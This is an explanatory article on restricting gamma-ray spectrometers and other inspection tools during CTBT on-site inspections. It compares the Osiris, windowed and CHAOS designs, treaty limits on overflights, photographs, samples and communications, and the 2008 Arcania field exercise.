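*A Gamma-Ray Spectrometer for CTBT On-Site Inspections* (2013), an early conference abstract on Osiris, promised "robust protection" for sensitive spectra. The version the developers described two years later fell short of that. Its data filter was entirely software, and the laptop saved the raw spectrum to its hard disk. The detector also had a small built-in computer that could show the spectrum on its own screen and save it to a removable memory card, so an inspector could have bypassed the filter by reading that screen.

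The developers acknowledged these problems and planned hardware changes and encryption. In 2016 they switched to a different spectrometer. Its standard version keeps the latest spectrum even without power, so they had the manufacturer, ORTEC, modify it to erase the spectrum whenever someone unplugs the cable to the laptop.

By January 2018 the software was also encrypting the raw spectra before saving them. It encrypts each file with a public key, and only the matching private key can decrypt it. That key stays on a supervisory computer that does not travel with the instrument. The developers tried to open the encrypted files with ordinary analysis programs and could not read them. A digital fingerprint saved with each file shows whether the contents have changed.

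This protects the files well if the laptop is stolen, but an inspected state has to worry about whoever holds the private key. If the Technical Secretariat holds it, the full spectrum of the soil outside an enrichment plant will leave the country in a form the Secretariat can read. If the state keeps it, inspectors cannot re-examine a disputed result without the state's help. The two sides could encrypt the files so that opening them requires a key from each. The 1998 design would have avoided the problem by saving nothing, but would have left nothing to check if the two sides later disagreed about a result.

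The procedures in the 2019 report leave two other gaps. The first is that the user chooses the public key from a file on the laptop, so a dishonest inspector could substitute one whose private key he held. To prevent this, the state would need to supply the key itself or check which one the software was using.

The spectrometer also works with ordinary software. Technicians are told to test it by connecting it to a computer running a standard program that displays the whole spectrum, and to remove any such program from the Osiris laptop before it goes into the field. Unplugging the laptop erases the old spectrum, but an inspector could connect another computer and record a new one. The state would therefore have to guard or seal the laptop and the spectrometer together. An Israeli proposal, *Method for Applying Measurement Restrictions to a High-Purity Germanium Detector*, would restrict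 the measurement with hardware as well as software.

In 2015 Caffrey and colleagues planned to test how well the filter hides real uranium and plutonium. During the field tests, they would place samples of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 near the instrument and check that the display did not reveal them and that they did not disturb the other results. The 2018 report on the field tests does not give a result for this check, so the evidence that Osiris measures fission products correctly is much better than the evidence that it hides sensitive information.

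### Field tests and later development

The original spectrometer was used in the 2014 exercise in Jordan, mounted on a tripod with the detector facing the ground. If caesium-137 lay evenly across flat ground, a detector one metre up would receive 57 per cent of the counts in the caesium peak from within 10 metres and 90 per cent from within 68 metres. A detector just outside a restricted-access site would therefore also measure some of the soil inside it.

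In March 2017 the developers took two of the newer instruments to the former Nevada Test Site. They placed a six-month-old source of fission products a metre below each detector, at two locations, one with fifteen times the background radiation of the other. Osiris identified zirconium-95 and niobium-95 at both. The test was fairly modest, since the developers knew what the source contained and where it was. The source should also still have contained more than half of its original cerium-144, but the report does not mention detecting it. On the last day a storm pulled one spectrometer off its tripod, but the one-metre fall did not damage it.

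A longer test in Idaho gives stronger evidence that the measurements are accurate. Osiris measured a commercial source almost every day for nearly a year while its fission products decayed. The developers compared the results for six radionuclides with curves calculated from the known half-lives, and the results matched the curves closely as activity fell by a factor of up to about a thousand. Unlike the 2015 scores, this result does not depend on agreement with another program that uses the same code. In another test, one spectrometer measured the activity of a caesium-137 source to within about 1 per cent on average, and the other to within about 3 per cent.

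Development continued until at least 2019, and the software reached version 1.7.9 in July of that year. By October 2018 the laboratories had licensed Osiris to ORTEC, and they rated it at level 8 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, which means the system is complete and has passed its tests. Level 9 requires successful use in real operations. ORTEC then asked the laboratories to repeat some of the earlier tests with the current software, and by September 2019 they had repeated five.

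There seems to be no later public report on its development. The Preparatory Commission's staff said in 2025 that their high-resolution spectrometers were ready for a large exercise, but it is unclear whether any of them use Osiris.

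## Spectrometers that discard data before an inspector can see it

Osiris keeps an encrypted copy of the full spectrum, so the inspected state has to trust whoever holds the key. The state would have less to fear if the instrument never collected the sensitive data, or deleted them immediately. A designer could try to block the unwanted gamma rays in front of the detector, choose a detector too coarse to show the secrets, or delete parts of the spectrum as it builds up.

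### Lead filters and coarser detectors

Aviv considered filtering out chosen energies by placing layers of shielding between the sample and the detector, but concluded that this is physically impossible. Shielding generally absorbs a larger share of low-energy rays than of high-energy ones, so it cannot remove one peak and spare its neighbours. About 3.4 millimetres of lead would cut uranium-235's 186 keV rays to a hundredth. But the same lead would let through only about one in 5,000 of the 145 keV rays from cerium-141, which inspectors need, and it would still let through about three-quarters of the 1,001 keV rays that reveal uranium-238.

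Of the four detectors that Burnett and colleagues simulated, only germanium could separate the relevant isotopes. Sodium iodide and lanthanum bromide failed even for debris a year old, when many of the short-lived isotopes have decayed. So did cadmium zinc telluride, a room-temperature semiconductor with a resolution between theirs and germanium's. Any of these three coarser detectors would have been a simple way to hide the details without either side having to trust software.

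Peak width explains much of this. A 662 keV peak in lanthanum bromide is about 20 keV wide, less than half its width in sodium iodide, but the peaks inspectors use to compare zirconium-95 and niobium-95 are only 9 keV apart. In 1998, Kreek and colleagues judged that cadmium zinc telluride detected too few gamma rays above about 300 keV to be of much use, and the main peaks of caesium-137, zirconium-95, niobium-95 and lanthanum-140 are all above that energy.

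A coarse detector can also still reveal what a state wants to hide. Nuclear inspectors have long used sodium iodide detectors to measure uranium enrichment from the 186 keV peak, in containers that hold little besides uranium. If test-ban inspectors had to use such a detector, they could lose most of their evidence and still learn the enrichment of the state's uranium.

### What an energy window keeps

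Aviv and his colleagues at Soreq developed a method that deletes most of the spectrum and shows inspectors the rest. The seventeen relevant radionuclides emit gamma rays at about 360 energies. Aviv selected strong peaks with few others nearby and kept the energies around them in 23 windows. More than three-quarters of the spectrum is blocked. If the spectrum runs to 3,000 keV, the windows together cover less than 750 keV, or under 33 keV each on average.

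Inside the windows, inspectors can work much as they normally would. They watch the peaks grow during the measurement, fit them with standard software, examine the background on either side and calculate how much of each isotope is present. The instrument saves the limited spectrum as a text file, so other analysts can repeat the work later. An Osiris user, by contrast, can read a peak's area but cannot see whether the software fitted the peak properly.

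Calibration is harder because most of the peaks from an ordinary calibration source would fall outside the windows, a problem that Kreek and colleagues had foreseen. Aviv proposes using europium-154 and holmium-166m, which have peaks inside the windows. Europium-154 has a peak beside lanthanum-140's at 1,596 keV, and holmium-166m has one beside iodine-131's at 364 keV. Because these peaks are close together, his survey also lists both isotopes among those that inspectors might confuse with the relevant ones.

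The method also depends on keeping the amplification constant. A dishonest inspector who turned it down by about a third could make uranium's 1,001 keV peak appear in the window for caesium-137 at 662 keV. To prevent this, Aviv would keep the electronics out of the user's reach and lock most of the settings. A pulse generator would also feed in artificial pulses of constant size, which should always appear at the same point in the spectrum.

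By 2017 Soreq had a working model, made from a germanium detector, a computer and a commercial electronics box called Lynx. Inspectors had already used the Lynx in exercises, including the one in Jordan in 2014. Aviv left data security for later work, which is a serious gap because such a box ordinarily collects the full spectrum before passing it to the computer. If the deletion happens in the computer, an inspector could connect a different computer and read everything, as with Osiris.

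### How closely the limited spectra matched the originals

To test the windows, Aviv analysed more than 400 measured and simulated spectra twice with a commercial program, Genie 2000, once whole and once with the blocked parts removed. The spectra represented explosions near the ground and underground, a reactor accident and a nuclear waste site, between one day and two years after the event. He also added different amounts of natural background. To pass, the limited version had to meet these conditions:

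- It had to show every peak inside the windows.
- The area of each peak had to be within 5 per cent of the original, and its width within 15 per cent.
- The smallest detectable amount of each isotope had to be within 5 per cent of the original.

At least 99.8 per cent of the results passed on each measure. *A method for limiting data acquisition in a high-resolution gamma-ray spectrometer* (Aviv and Lipshtat, 2018) extended the comparison to more than 1,000 spectra and found the two versions "practically identical" for detecting and measuring the relevant radionuclides.

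This is good evidence that deleting the rest of the spectrum hardly disturbs the remaining peaks, but much weaker evidence that the identifications are correct. Aviv was checking only for differences between the two versions, so he counted a false identification as a pass if the program made it in both. With the full spectrum, a skilled analyst might have used a peak in the deleted part to correct the mistake. Aviv mentions in *A Method for Applying Measurement Restrictions to a High-Purity Germanium Detector* (2017) that outside gamma analysts also tested the method, but he does not report their results.

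### Peaks that share a window

Aviv separately surveyed which isotopes could be confused with the relevant radionuclides. He searched nuclear databases for other isotopes with a peak within 2 keV of any of 40 peaks of the relevant radionuclides, excluding very weak peaks and isotopes with half-lives under 12 hours. He found 770 overlaps. Of these, 520 involved isotopes such as terbium-151 that are neither natural nor products of fission or activation, so inspectors would rarely find them in soil. Another 180 involved other fission or activation products, 66 involved natural radioactivity, and four involved another relevant radionuclide.

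The risk depends heavily on which peak the window protects:

| Relevant peak | Isotopes that could interfere | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Praseodymium-144 at 2,186 keV | 5 | Europium-156 |
| Lanthanum-140 at 1,596 keV | 7 | Europium-154 |
| Iodine-131 at 364 keV | 11 | Holmium-166m |
| Caesium-134 at 604 keV | 17 | Antimony-124, antimony-125 |
| Cerium-144 at 80 keV | 30 | Radium-226, iodine-131 |
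| Neodymium-147 at 91 keV | 30 | Uranium-235, uranium-238 |

Aviv estimates that ordinary methods can resolve about 95 per cent of the overlaps, which would leave nearly 40 unresolved. One method is to look for the suspected isotope's other peaks. Cerium-144 emits about seven times as many gamma rays at 133.5 keV as at 80.1 keV, so if a window at 133.5 keV is empty, inspectors can rule out cerium as the source of a strong peak at 80 keV, even though they may not be able to identify the actual source. This works less well when the signal is weak or when several isotopes contribute to the same peak.

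A designer can avoid some of the worst overlaps by choosing another peak. Neodymium-147, for example, also emits at 531 keV, though only about half as often as at 91 keV. But cerium-141 has only one useful peak, at 145.4 keV, which is close to a uranium-235 peak at 143.8 keV. Any window wide enough to measure the cerium would also show the uranium.

Niobium-95's only peak, at 766 keV, likewise overlaps with one from uranium-238. Suppose inspectors outside the old enrichment plant see a peak at 143.8 keV in the cerium window and one at 766 keV in the niobium window, but no zirconium-95. They could reasonably attribute both peaks to uranium and roughly estimate its enrichment, even though the instrument had deleted the better-known peaks at 186 and 1,001 keV. To prevent this, the state would have to close at least one window. The inspectors would then lose cerium-141 or niobium-95, and without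 niobium-95 they could not use the zirconium clock.

### What the background inside a window reveals

*CHAOS During an OSI* (Britton and Davies, 2019) describes further problems with windows. Britton and Davies work at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. They report that peak-fitting programs work poorly at the edge of a window, where the number of counts jumps from zero to many.

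Estimating the background from fewer counts also makes weak peaks harder to detect. Suppose the background is 100 counts per keV and the peak occupies 4 keV, so about 400 background counts lie under it. With 4 keV of background on each side, the combined uncertainty is √(400 + 200), or about 24 counts. With only 1 keV on each side, it is √(400 + 800), or about 35. If the program requires a peak to be three times the uncertainty, the smallest peak it can detect rises from about 73 counts to 104. A wider window solves this but shows the inspectors more of the spectrum. Aviv's good results suggest that his windows are wide enough.

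Even a window that contains no sensitive peak can reveal something about isotopes whose peaks lie outside it. Gamma rays from a strong cobalt-60 source, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV, would raise the Compton continuum in the niobium window at 766 keV but not in the lanthanum window at 1,596 keV. An analyst could infer from the difference that a strong source was emitting gamma rays at energies between the two windows, though not necessarily that it was cobalt.

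Some traces are more specific. A 1,001 keV ray from uranium-238's decay product can lose at most about 797 keV in a single collision, so the continuum from these rays drops sharply at that energy. If the instrument had a window there for caesium-134's 796 keV peak, and there were enough uranium, an analyst might recognise the drop.

Gamma rays above 1,022 keV can also turn into an electron and a positron inside the detector, and the positron soon disappears, producing two 511 keV rays. If both escape, the detector records 1,022 keV too little. For thallium-208, which emits at 2,615 keV, this produces a small peak at 1,593 keV, just inside the lanthanum window. Ordinary soil contains some thallium-208 from natural thorium, but an unusual amount might point to uranium-232, a contaminant of uranium that has been through a reactor.

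A patch of dust would probably produce too few counts to reveal these subtler clues, so they matter most near a large quantity of material. The designer could also subtract the continuum before displaying the spectrum, but inspectors could then no longer judge the background themselves.

### CHAOS and its four analyses

The British prototype is called CHAOS, short for Coincidence-based High-resolution Analysis for OSI (on-site inspection) Spectrometry. It has two germanium detectors that face each other with the sample between them. It can run with one detector, but using both allows coincidence counting.

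Many isotopes emit two or more gamma rays in a single decay. When a caesium-134 nucleus decays, for example, it often emits rays of 605 and 796 keV almost together. If one detector records 605 keV and the other records 796 keV within a millionth of a second, caesium-134 is by far the most likely source, because unrelated rays seldom arrive so close together. If each detector recorded one background ray a second near each of these energies, it would collect about 86,400 background counts a day at 605 keV, but chance would produce a false pair only about once every three days. The actual rate of false pairs would be somewhat higher because some natural isotopes also emit several rays at once.

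This also makes the possible sources of a ray near 80 keV easier to tell apart, because the rays that accompany it have different energies. Iodine-131 emits its 80 keV ray together with one at 284 keV, and barium-133 often emits its 81 keV ray with one at 356 keV. Cerium-144's 80 keV ray can follow one at 53 keV.

But coincidence counting needs a stronger sample or a longer measurement. If each detector captures the full energy of 5 per cent of the rays, the two together record a given ray in 10 per cent of decays but a matching pair in only 0.5 per cent.

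Britton and Davies say that 14 of the 17 relevant radionuclides have a coincidence signature. Caesium-137 and niobium-95 do not, because each emits only one useful gamma ray. Zirconium-95 has at best a weak one, because it hardly ever emits both of its main gamma rays in the same decay. The second detector therefore adds little for zirconium-95 and niobium-95, the pair that inspectors would most like to use for dating.

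CHAOS records the time and energy of every ray and holds this list in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. A small computer in the electronics unit sorts the list in four ways:

- the full spectrum
- a spectrum limited to energy windows, of which there can be up to 200
- a coincidence spectrum, made from rays that reached both detectors together
- an anti-coincidence spectrum, made from rays that reached only one detector, which helps with isotopes that emit a single ray

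The unit analyses all four automatically and compares the results. In its most restricted setting, it reports only the relevant radionuclides, each with a confidence factor based on those results. Agreement between the full and limited spectra adds fairly little confidence, because both contain the same counts and a fault in the peak-fitting could affect both. The coincidence result is better confirmation, although it still depends on the same detectors and calibration.

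### Five samples and 250 spectra

Britton and Davies wanted several analyses because peak-search software makes errors. They ran a commercial program on 250 spectra of fresh fission products from various detectors. Every sample needed some fitting by hand, and in about 10 per cent of the spectra the program fitted a major peak badly or missed it altogether. One difficult case was the overlap between cerium-144 at 133.5 keV and barium-140 at 132.7 keV.

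At that rate, if the errors were independent, a team that analysed 20 samples automatically would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one severe error. Inspection samples would usually be older and simpler than these, so the real rate should be lower. But such errors are a concern for any design that hides the spectrum, Osiris included, because the inspectors could not see that a fit had gone wrong. Aviv's comparison could also fail to reveal them, because a commercial program that misses a peak in the full spectrum may well miss it in the limited one too, and the two results would then match.

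The British team tested the complete system on five samples:

| Sample | What it contained | What it represented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fission products, with over 100 radionuclides found by ordinary analysis | The freshest debris an inspection is likely to find |
| 2 | Fission products, with over 20 radionuclides found by ordinary analysis | Debris of a realistic age |
| 3 | Highly enriched uranium and no relevant radionuclides | A sensitive sample |
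| 4 | 100 grams of soil with only natural radioactivity | Clean ground |
| 5 | A used air filter with no relevant radionuclides | Typical background |

The uranium sample tests whether CHAOS hides the uranium and whether it mistakes uranium's peak at 143.8 keV for cerium-141. A state might most want to hide its uranium where fission products are also present, but Britton and Davies do not describe any of the five samples as a deliberate mixture of the two. Their slides also give no detection or false-alarm rates for the samples, so they don't show how well CHAOS performed.

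### What each side has to trust

Researchers who design instruments for checking nuclear warheads call this kind of protection an information barrier. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* gives it two tasks: it must reveal only information that is not sensitive, and what it reveals must accurately reflect the measurement. The inspected state cares most about secrecy and the inspectors about accuracy, and the three spectrometers divide the risks differently:

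| | Osiris | Windows of Aviv and Lipshtat | CHAOS in its most restricted setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | The full spectrum, encrypted | The limited spectrum | Data on an encrypted internal store; the full list of rays only in volatile memory |
| What inspectors can check | The energies and areas of the relevant peaks | The shape of each peak and the background around it | The reported isotopes and their confidence factors |
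| What the state must trust | The filter and the holder of the key | That nobody can move the windows or reach the deleted data | That the unit runs the agreed program and keeps no hidden copy |
| What inspectors must trust | The fitting and identification | That the windows include the peaks they need | The whole analysis |

Britton and Davies (2019) write in a conference abstract that the restricted mode records "zero information" about other radionuclides. That claim can only apply to what CHAOS keeps or reports, because the full spectrum is one of its four analyses and must be held in memory for a time. CHAOS is therefore closer to Osiris than to the Israeli design.

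Its developers have gone further than most to let others check the software. They say the code is open and readable, and they count about 18,700 lines in the main parts, which a few specialists could read in several weeks. That count excludes the external libraries and the Linux operating system, which are far longer. Once the team has verified the program and loaded it into the electronics unit, nobody can change it.

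They also suggest that the unit could be cheap enough to leave in the inspected state. This would address the fear of a hidden memory chip better than any seal, since any such chip would stay in the country. The inspectors could take the costly germanium detectors home. However, they would have no raw data to re-examine if the state later disputed the result.

Checking the instrument in the field for tampering is harder. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) compares a spectrometer in the field with a trusted copy by giving both varied inputs and looking for differences in their outputs. The method detected a trial case of tampering despite the normal differences between detectors, but the test involved only three detectors, all sodium iodide, and a change in surroundings could cause a false alarm. The comparison would help inspectors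 who suspected the state of altering a spectrometer's readings. It would be less useful to a state that feared someone was secretly copying the spectrum, because copying need not change the output.

### How much should the instrument hide?

Designers cannot say which spectrometer is best until states decide how much an inspector may see. At the June 2019 conference in Vienna, Britton and Davies complained that states had not yet defined the required level of restriction. They described three possibilities: inspectors might see the full spectrum but report only the relevant radionuclides, see only the windows, or see no spectrum and receive an automatic result. CHAOS can provide any of these, and can also reduce the result to a traffic light that shows only whether a relevant radionuclide is present. The traffic light would be enough under the narrow reading of paragraph 89(b).

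Britton and Davies also gave an example in which windows would be useless. An inspected state might say that letting anyone measure gamma energies associated with actinides (heavy elements that include uranium and plutonium) would break its obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them, and the state would presumably argue that the measurements could reveal something about weapons material. This, they said, would leave an analyst no part of the spectrum to examine.

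This is probably an extreme interpretation. None of the interfering isotopes that Aviv lists for lanthanum-140's peak at 1,596 keV and praseodymium-144's at 2,186 keV is an actinide. A state could still object to weaker peaks or to traces in the continuum, but it would then have to seek an alternative. An automatic analysis with no visible spectrum might be an acceptable compromise.

It is unclear whether the Preparatory Commission's members have agreed on a level since 2019. Any agreed level would be provisional until the treaty enters into force.

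An adjustable instrument such as CHAOS would let states postpone the decision, but someone has to choose its settings before deployment, and the inspected state negotiates restrictions only after the inspection team arrives. If the state then demanded a stricter setting, someone would have to load new software into a sealed instrument, which might invalidate its certificate. The team could avoid this by bringing several sealed electronics units, each with a different setting, and connecting the one that both sides accepted.

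## Limits on photographs, flights, samples and communications

States have agreed on a list of relevant radionuclides, so engineers can build a spectrometer that reports those and hides the rest. No such list exists for what a photograph may show, and the treaty mostly limits cameras, aircraft, samples and radios in other ways. The inspected state can keep an instrument off an aircraft, keep the aircraft away from a site, hold back a photograph after inspectors have taken it, or reject an individual inspector in advance.

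### One flight by right

Paragraphs 71 to 85 of the Protocol give the team the right to one overflight of the inspection area, of up to 12 hours. Inspectors use it to orient themselves, choose where to search on the ground and collect evidence. According to the US government's commentary, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators wanted to define this right carefully because many states are sensitive about overflights.

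| | First flight | Further flights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the inspected state have to agree? | No | Yes |
| What inspectors may use | Field glasses, passive location finders, video cameras, hand-held still cameras | The same, plus multispectral and infrared imagers, gamma spectrometers and magnetic mapping |

Magnetic mapping also has to wait until the inspection continues past the progress report.

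Twelve hours is enough to survey 1,000 square kilometres carefully once. A helicopter flying at 100 kilometres an hour along lines one kilometre apart would need about ten hours, plus time for turns.

The aircraft must stay over the inspection area and no higher than 1,500 metres. It carries up to four inspectors and two of the state's representatives. Over sensitive sites, the state may restrict the altitude, the number of passes, the time spent hovering and the kinds of measurement. In exceptional cases, and with reasonable justification, it may forbid flight over a site, though it must then try to offer an alternative. These powers protect things that are hard to cover, such as the layout of a base. Inspectors may also lose their best view of fresh digging or a cable trench as a result.

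The ceiling gives inspectors some protection, because the state can make them fly higher over a site but not above 1,500 metres. From that height, a camera with an 85 millimetre lens and pixels four micrometres apart would record about seven centimetres of ground per pixel, which in clear air is easily enough to make out a vehicle.

The need for consent to further flights matters most at restricted-access sites. Hardly any of the gamma rays from caesium-137 would reach a detector at the boundary a kilometre away, but about 40 per cent of those travelling straight up would pass through 100 metres of air without being scattered or absorbed. An airborne spectrometer could therefore find a contaminated patch that inspectors on the ground would miss. It could also detect uranium, so a state might be more willing to consent if the spectrometer reported only the relevant radionuclides.

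The state may supply the aircraft and crew, which removes the risk of hidden sensors in the airframe. If the Secretariat provides the aircraft, the state may check its equipment but must finish in time for the inspection to start within 72 hours of the team's arrival.

A state that supplies the aircraft can also weaken the inspection without openly refusing anything. Henderson (2010) notes in *Primer on Use of Multi-Spectral and Infra Red Imaging for On-Site Inspections* that ordinary aircraft windows block the infrared light that thermal cameras use. A state could agree to an infrared flight and then provide a helicopter with no window that opens. Henderson proposes writing the need for an open port or similar arrangement into the Operational Manual. Inspectors also have to fit their equipment into aircraft they may never have seen. Rowlands and Sokolov report in *Optimizing the initial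 and multispectral overflight configurations* that redesigned equipment has shortened installation.

### What infrared images would add

An ordinary camera records three colours. A multispectral imager records perhaps ten to a hundred bands of light, some of them infrared, and can distinguish materials that look alike to the eye. Inspectors may use one on the ground without special consent, but Henderson expects it to be most useful from the air. He lists what it might find and how much detail it would need:

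| Sign of a test | Preferred pixel size on the ground | Largest usable pixel | How long the sign lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants stressed by the ground shock | 10–30 m | 1 km | Mostly gone after a week |
| Disturbed soil | 10–30 m | 1 km | Weeks if dry, hours to days in rain or wind |
| Hot spots | 1 m | Just under 10 m | Years, but nobody knows how soon they form |
| Equipment, cables and other human traces | 0.1–0.3 m | 1 m | Weeks to months |
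| Recent traffic on dirt roads | 0.1–0.3 m | 1 m | Days to weeks |

Inspectors would lose little evidence if they were refused permission to measure vegetation from the air. In 1993 American scientists set off about a kiloton of chemical explosive under a mesa in Nevada and measured the vegetation from the air. The plants' stress peaked 56 hours later and had largely disappeared after seven days. An inspection team may not start work until nine days after the inspection is requested, which would probably be too late to detect the stress.

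Heat is also an unreliable sign. Rock conducts it so slowly that warmth from an explosion 200 metres down would take more than 200 years to reach the surface. Hot water or air can rise faster through cracks. Researchers have measured ground up to 8 degrees warmer near old tests, but only two years or more after the explosions.

Losing the evidence from vehicle tracks and disturbed soil is more serious. The inspectors' own vehicles soon add new tracks, so a flight that the state delays for two weeks may be much less useful than one in the first few days.

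Markov (2019), in *Ways for Optimization of Multispectral including Infrared (MSIR) Imaging for On-Site Inspection*, notes that neither the treaty nor the draft manual limits the number or choice of spectral bands, so imagers have no equivalent of the limit to seventeen radionuclides. Markov, who works at one of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, argues that inspectors should have good grounds for each part of the spectrum they use. An inspected state might well agree, since an imager with many bands could identify the material in a waste heap and so give some indication of what a factory makes.

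No design for an imager with a measurement restriction seems to have been published, but existing technology offers two possible ways to build one. The first is to fix the spectral bands when the instrument is built. *Snapshot Spectral Imaging Technologies for On-Site Inspection* (Jones, Hagen and colleagues, 2015) describes compact imagers with colour filters bonded to the detector. The paper lists the fixed bands as a drawback, but an inspected state might welcome them, because changing the software could not recover a band that the detector never recorded separately.

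The other possibility is to make the pixels larger. Ten-metre pixels would hide the shape of a vehicle but still show a large area of disturbed soil. However, they would also hide cables and equipment. These are human traces, which Henderson considers the only kind of sign that every test leaves.

Henderson suggests that inspectors could switch the camera off over sensitive sites, or use a drone whose path one of the state's representatives controls. Experts had not agreed whether the treaty allows drones. According to *The application of airborne remote sensing during an On-Site Inspection*, inspectors propose each flight to answer a specific question, which should make it easier to negotiate a narrow route.

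If the state refuses altogether, inspectors can still use satellite images, which need no consent. The usefulness of these images depends on their resolution. Henderson and his colleagues applied the same analysis to two sets of images of the area around North Korea's 2009 test. They detected roads and mining in images with three-metre pixels but nothing unusual in Landsat images with 30-metre pixels. A state therefore gains little by forbidding a flight over something already visible in good commercial satellite images.

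### Photographs that inspectors may take but not keep

The state exercises much of its control over photographs after inspectors have taken them. Paragraph 61(e) lets it examine every photograph and measurement and receive copies. The state may keep any photograph, or part of one, that shows a sensitive site unrelated to the inspection. It may also keep the originals of the others, put photographs under joint seal inside its territory, or provide its own camera operator to take the pictures the team requests.

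If an inspector photographs a drilling rig with a military radar behind it, the state can cut the radar out of the photograph and let the team keep the part showing the rig. This protects the radar and barely affects the inspection. But a dishonest state could also cut out a spool of cable and call it military equipment, and the paragraph does not provide for anyone to settle the dispute.

Inspectors have some protection. According to CTBTO, a log must record the date, time, place and subject of each picture, so a record remains even if the state keeps the photograph. Paragraph 60(e) requires the team to document relevant facts, so an inspector who saw the spool can describe it in writing, though a description is weaker evidence than a picture. A joint seal should reveal any tampering with a disputed photograph, but the paragraph does not say who may later open it. If the state's camera operator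 takes blurred pictures, the team can look at them on the spot and ask for more.

The rules on originals made more sense for film, because whoever held the negative had the best version. A digital copy is identical to the original, so the state has to control every copy. Keeping the original protects nothing if another copy remains on an inspector's laptop.

Paragraph 61(e) lets the state keep photographs but not measurements. Under paragraph 60(e), inspectors must return material that turns out to be irrelevant, but a gamma spectrum may show both zirconium-95 from a test and uranium from an old enrichment plant. The inspectors could fairly call such a spectrum relevant and refuse to return it. A state that wants to hide the uranium therefore has good reason to restrict the spectrometer before the measurement.

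Under paragraph 60(g), the team must also give the state copies of the data it collects in the inspection area if the state asks for them. An innocent state can use the copies to find mistakes, but a guilty state can use them to see how close the inspectors are getting and perhaps clean up a place they have not yet reached. The state cannot demand to see the team's notes, because CTBTO's treaty text gives the inspectors' papers the same protection as a diplomat's.

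### Samples and the laboratories that test them

A soil sample is harder to restrict than a spectrum, because any uranium dust in the soil leaves with it. Even if a field spectrometer hid the uranium, a laboratory with the right equipment could measure its enrichment from the sample. Paragraphs 97 to 104 therefore require the team to analyse samples on site if it can, and allow the state's representatives to watch. The team may send samples to a laboratory elsewhere only if it demonstrates that it cannot do the necessary analysis on site.

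This may deprive inspectors of some of their most precise evidence, such as the ratio of caesium-135 to caesium-137, which takes specialised laboratory equipment to measure. A dispute over whether a sample may leave also takes time, during which the iodine-131 decays.

At least two designated laboratories must analyse each sample taken off site. The US commentary says that this rule aims to reduce errors through independent analyses, and that it does not exclude laboratories in the inspected state or the requesting state. Soil from beside an enrichment plant could therefore go to a laboratory in the requesting state. The Director-General, who chooses the laboratories and must protect the confidentiality of samples, could avoid this. But the inspected state has a right to watch only the analysis done on site, so it would have to trust a foreign laboratory not to look for uranium.

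The Secretariat compiles only the results relevant to the inspection. The state can comment on them before they go to the Executive Council and the other member states. Details of the equipment and methods are sent with the results.

The state may keep a portion of every sample, take a duplicate and ask for unused material back. This lets it challenge a mistaken result but leaves less material for the laboratories. If the state keeps half and two laboratories split the rest equally, each gets a quarter of the sample. An isotope would then have to be about four times as concentrated for a laboratory to detect it in the same counting time, if most of the background radiation comes from outside the sample. Inspectors can usually collect more soil, but they may be unable to sample a brief release of xenon again.

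The treaty makes the team's samples inviolable, which should stop officials from seizing them at the airport. Before the team leaves, it gives the state a list of the samples and other material it has taken, and a representative of each side signs it.

### Who may talk to whom

Under paragraph 62, inspectors may communicate with each other and with the Secretariat at all times. They may use their own approved equipment only with the state's consent, and only to the extent that the state does not give them access to other telecommunications. Tabassi and colleagues interpret this as requiring the state either to allow the inspectors' equipment or to provide its own.

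This protects the state's right to examine photographs. With a satellite link, an inspector could send a picture to Vienna before any official had seen it, and neither paragraph requires the examination to come first. The state could prevent this by providing a telephone line that carries speech but not images, but the team would then find it harder to get help from specialists in Vienna with a puzzling result.

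Inspectors may use codes when they communicate with the Secretariat, so the state can provide the line without being able to read the messages. The treaty does not mention codes for messages between team members. Officials might overhear where the inspectors plan to go next if the team discusses it over a state network, so the team would do better to make such plans in person.

The state can also influence who inspects it. When the Secretariat circulates its list of inspectors, each state has 30 days to reject names, and need not give reasons. It can object to an accepted inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days. Once the state receives notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone named in the mandate. A state might reject a weapons scientist who could learn a great deal from a glimpse of a workshop, although that scientist might also be the best at recognising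 a test site. If states reject so many people that inspections would suffer, the Director-General can raise the problem with the Executive Council.

The requesting state may also propose an observer, whom the inspected state can refuse within 12 hours of the inspection's approval. An accepted observer goes only where the inspected state allows, but the team must keep the observer informed of its findings, and the observer may contact the requesting state's embassy throughout. The requesting state could therefore learn the findings the same day, even if the inspected state carefully controls the team's telephones.

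## Whether a restricted inspection could still find a nuclear test

An inspected state could hide most of a gamma spectrum, cut pieces out of photographs, keep helicopters away from a base and decide which telephone the inspectors use. Inspectors could probably cope with any one of these limits. The Preparatory Commission tests how an inspection fares under several at once by holding integrated field exercises, in which national experts and its own staff spend weeks playing the inspectors and the inspected state. It held the first two in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, and began the third in Namibia in October 2026.

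### Arcania against the inspectors

The 2008 exercise took place at Semipalatinsk, where the Soviet Union had carried out 456 nuclear tests. In the scenario, the sensor network recorded a magnitude 4.05 event on 22 August in Arcania, an invented country that had stopped testing in 1989. Arcania said it was an earthquake. Its neighbour Fiducia requested an inspection, citing military activity near the site and caesium-137 that it had detected a few days after the event.

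Arms Control Today's *Major Exercise Tests CTBT On-Site Inspections* describes an exercise in which 40 inspectors, with 50 tonnes of equipment, had to inspect an area of 25 by 40 kilometres, the largest the treaty allows. The organisers compressed the inspection into 23 days, 17 of them in the field. Kazakhstan limited fieldwork to six hours a day for safety, so each inspector had at most 102 hours to help search 1,000 square kilometres with hardly any roads.

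Wang Jun led the inspectors. John Walker, a British expert, led the Arcanian side and was difficult from the first day. Johnson (2008) reports in *Despatch from the CTBT On-site Inspection in Arcania* that Arcania refused to admit Fiducia's observer, Colonel Ayam Aspay. Arcania also declared a no-fly zone, a low-flight zone and several restricted-access sites, and said it would permit only the one overflight the treaty requires.

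At the base, Arcania's equipment specialist kept finding broken seals on the containers, which meant that someone might have opened them but didn't show who or when. The inspectors replied that many of the seals had broken inside the host country, but he insisted on checking the contents against his specifications. The checks ran into the next morning and, together with safety briefings, made the team miss its first planned flight. Storms then grounded the helicopter for two more days.

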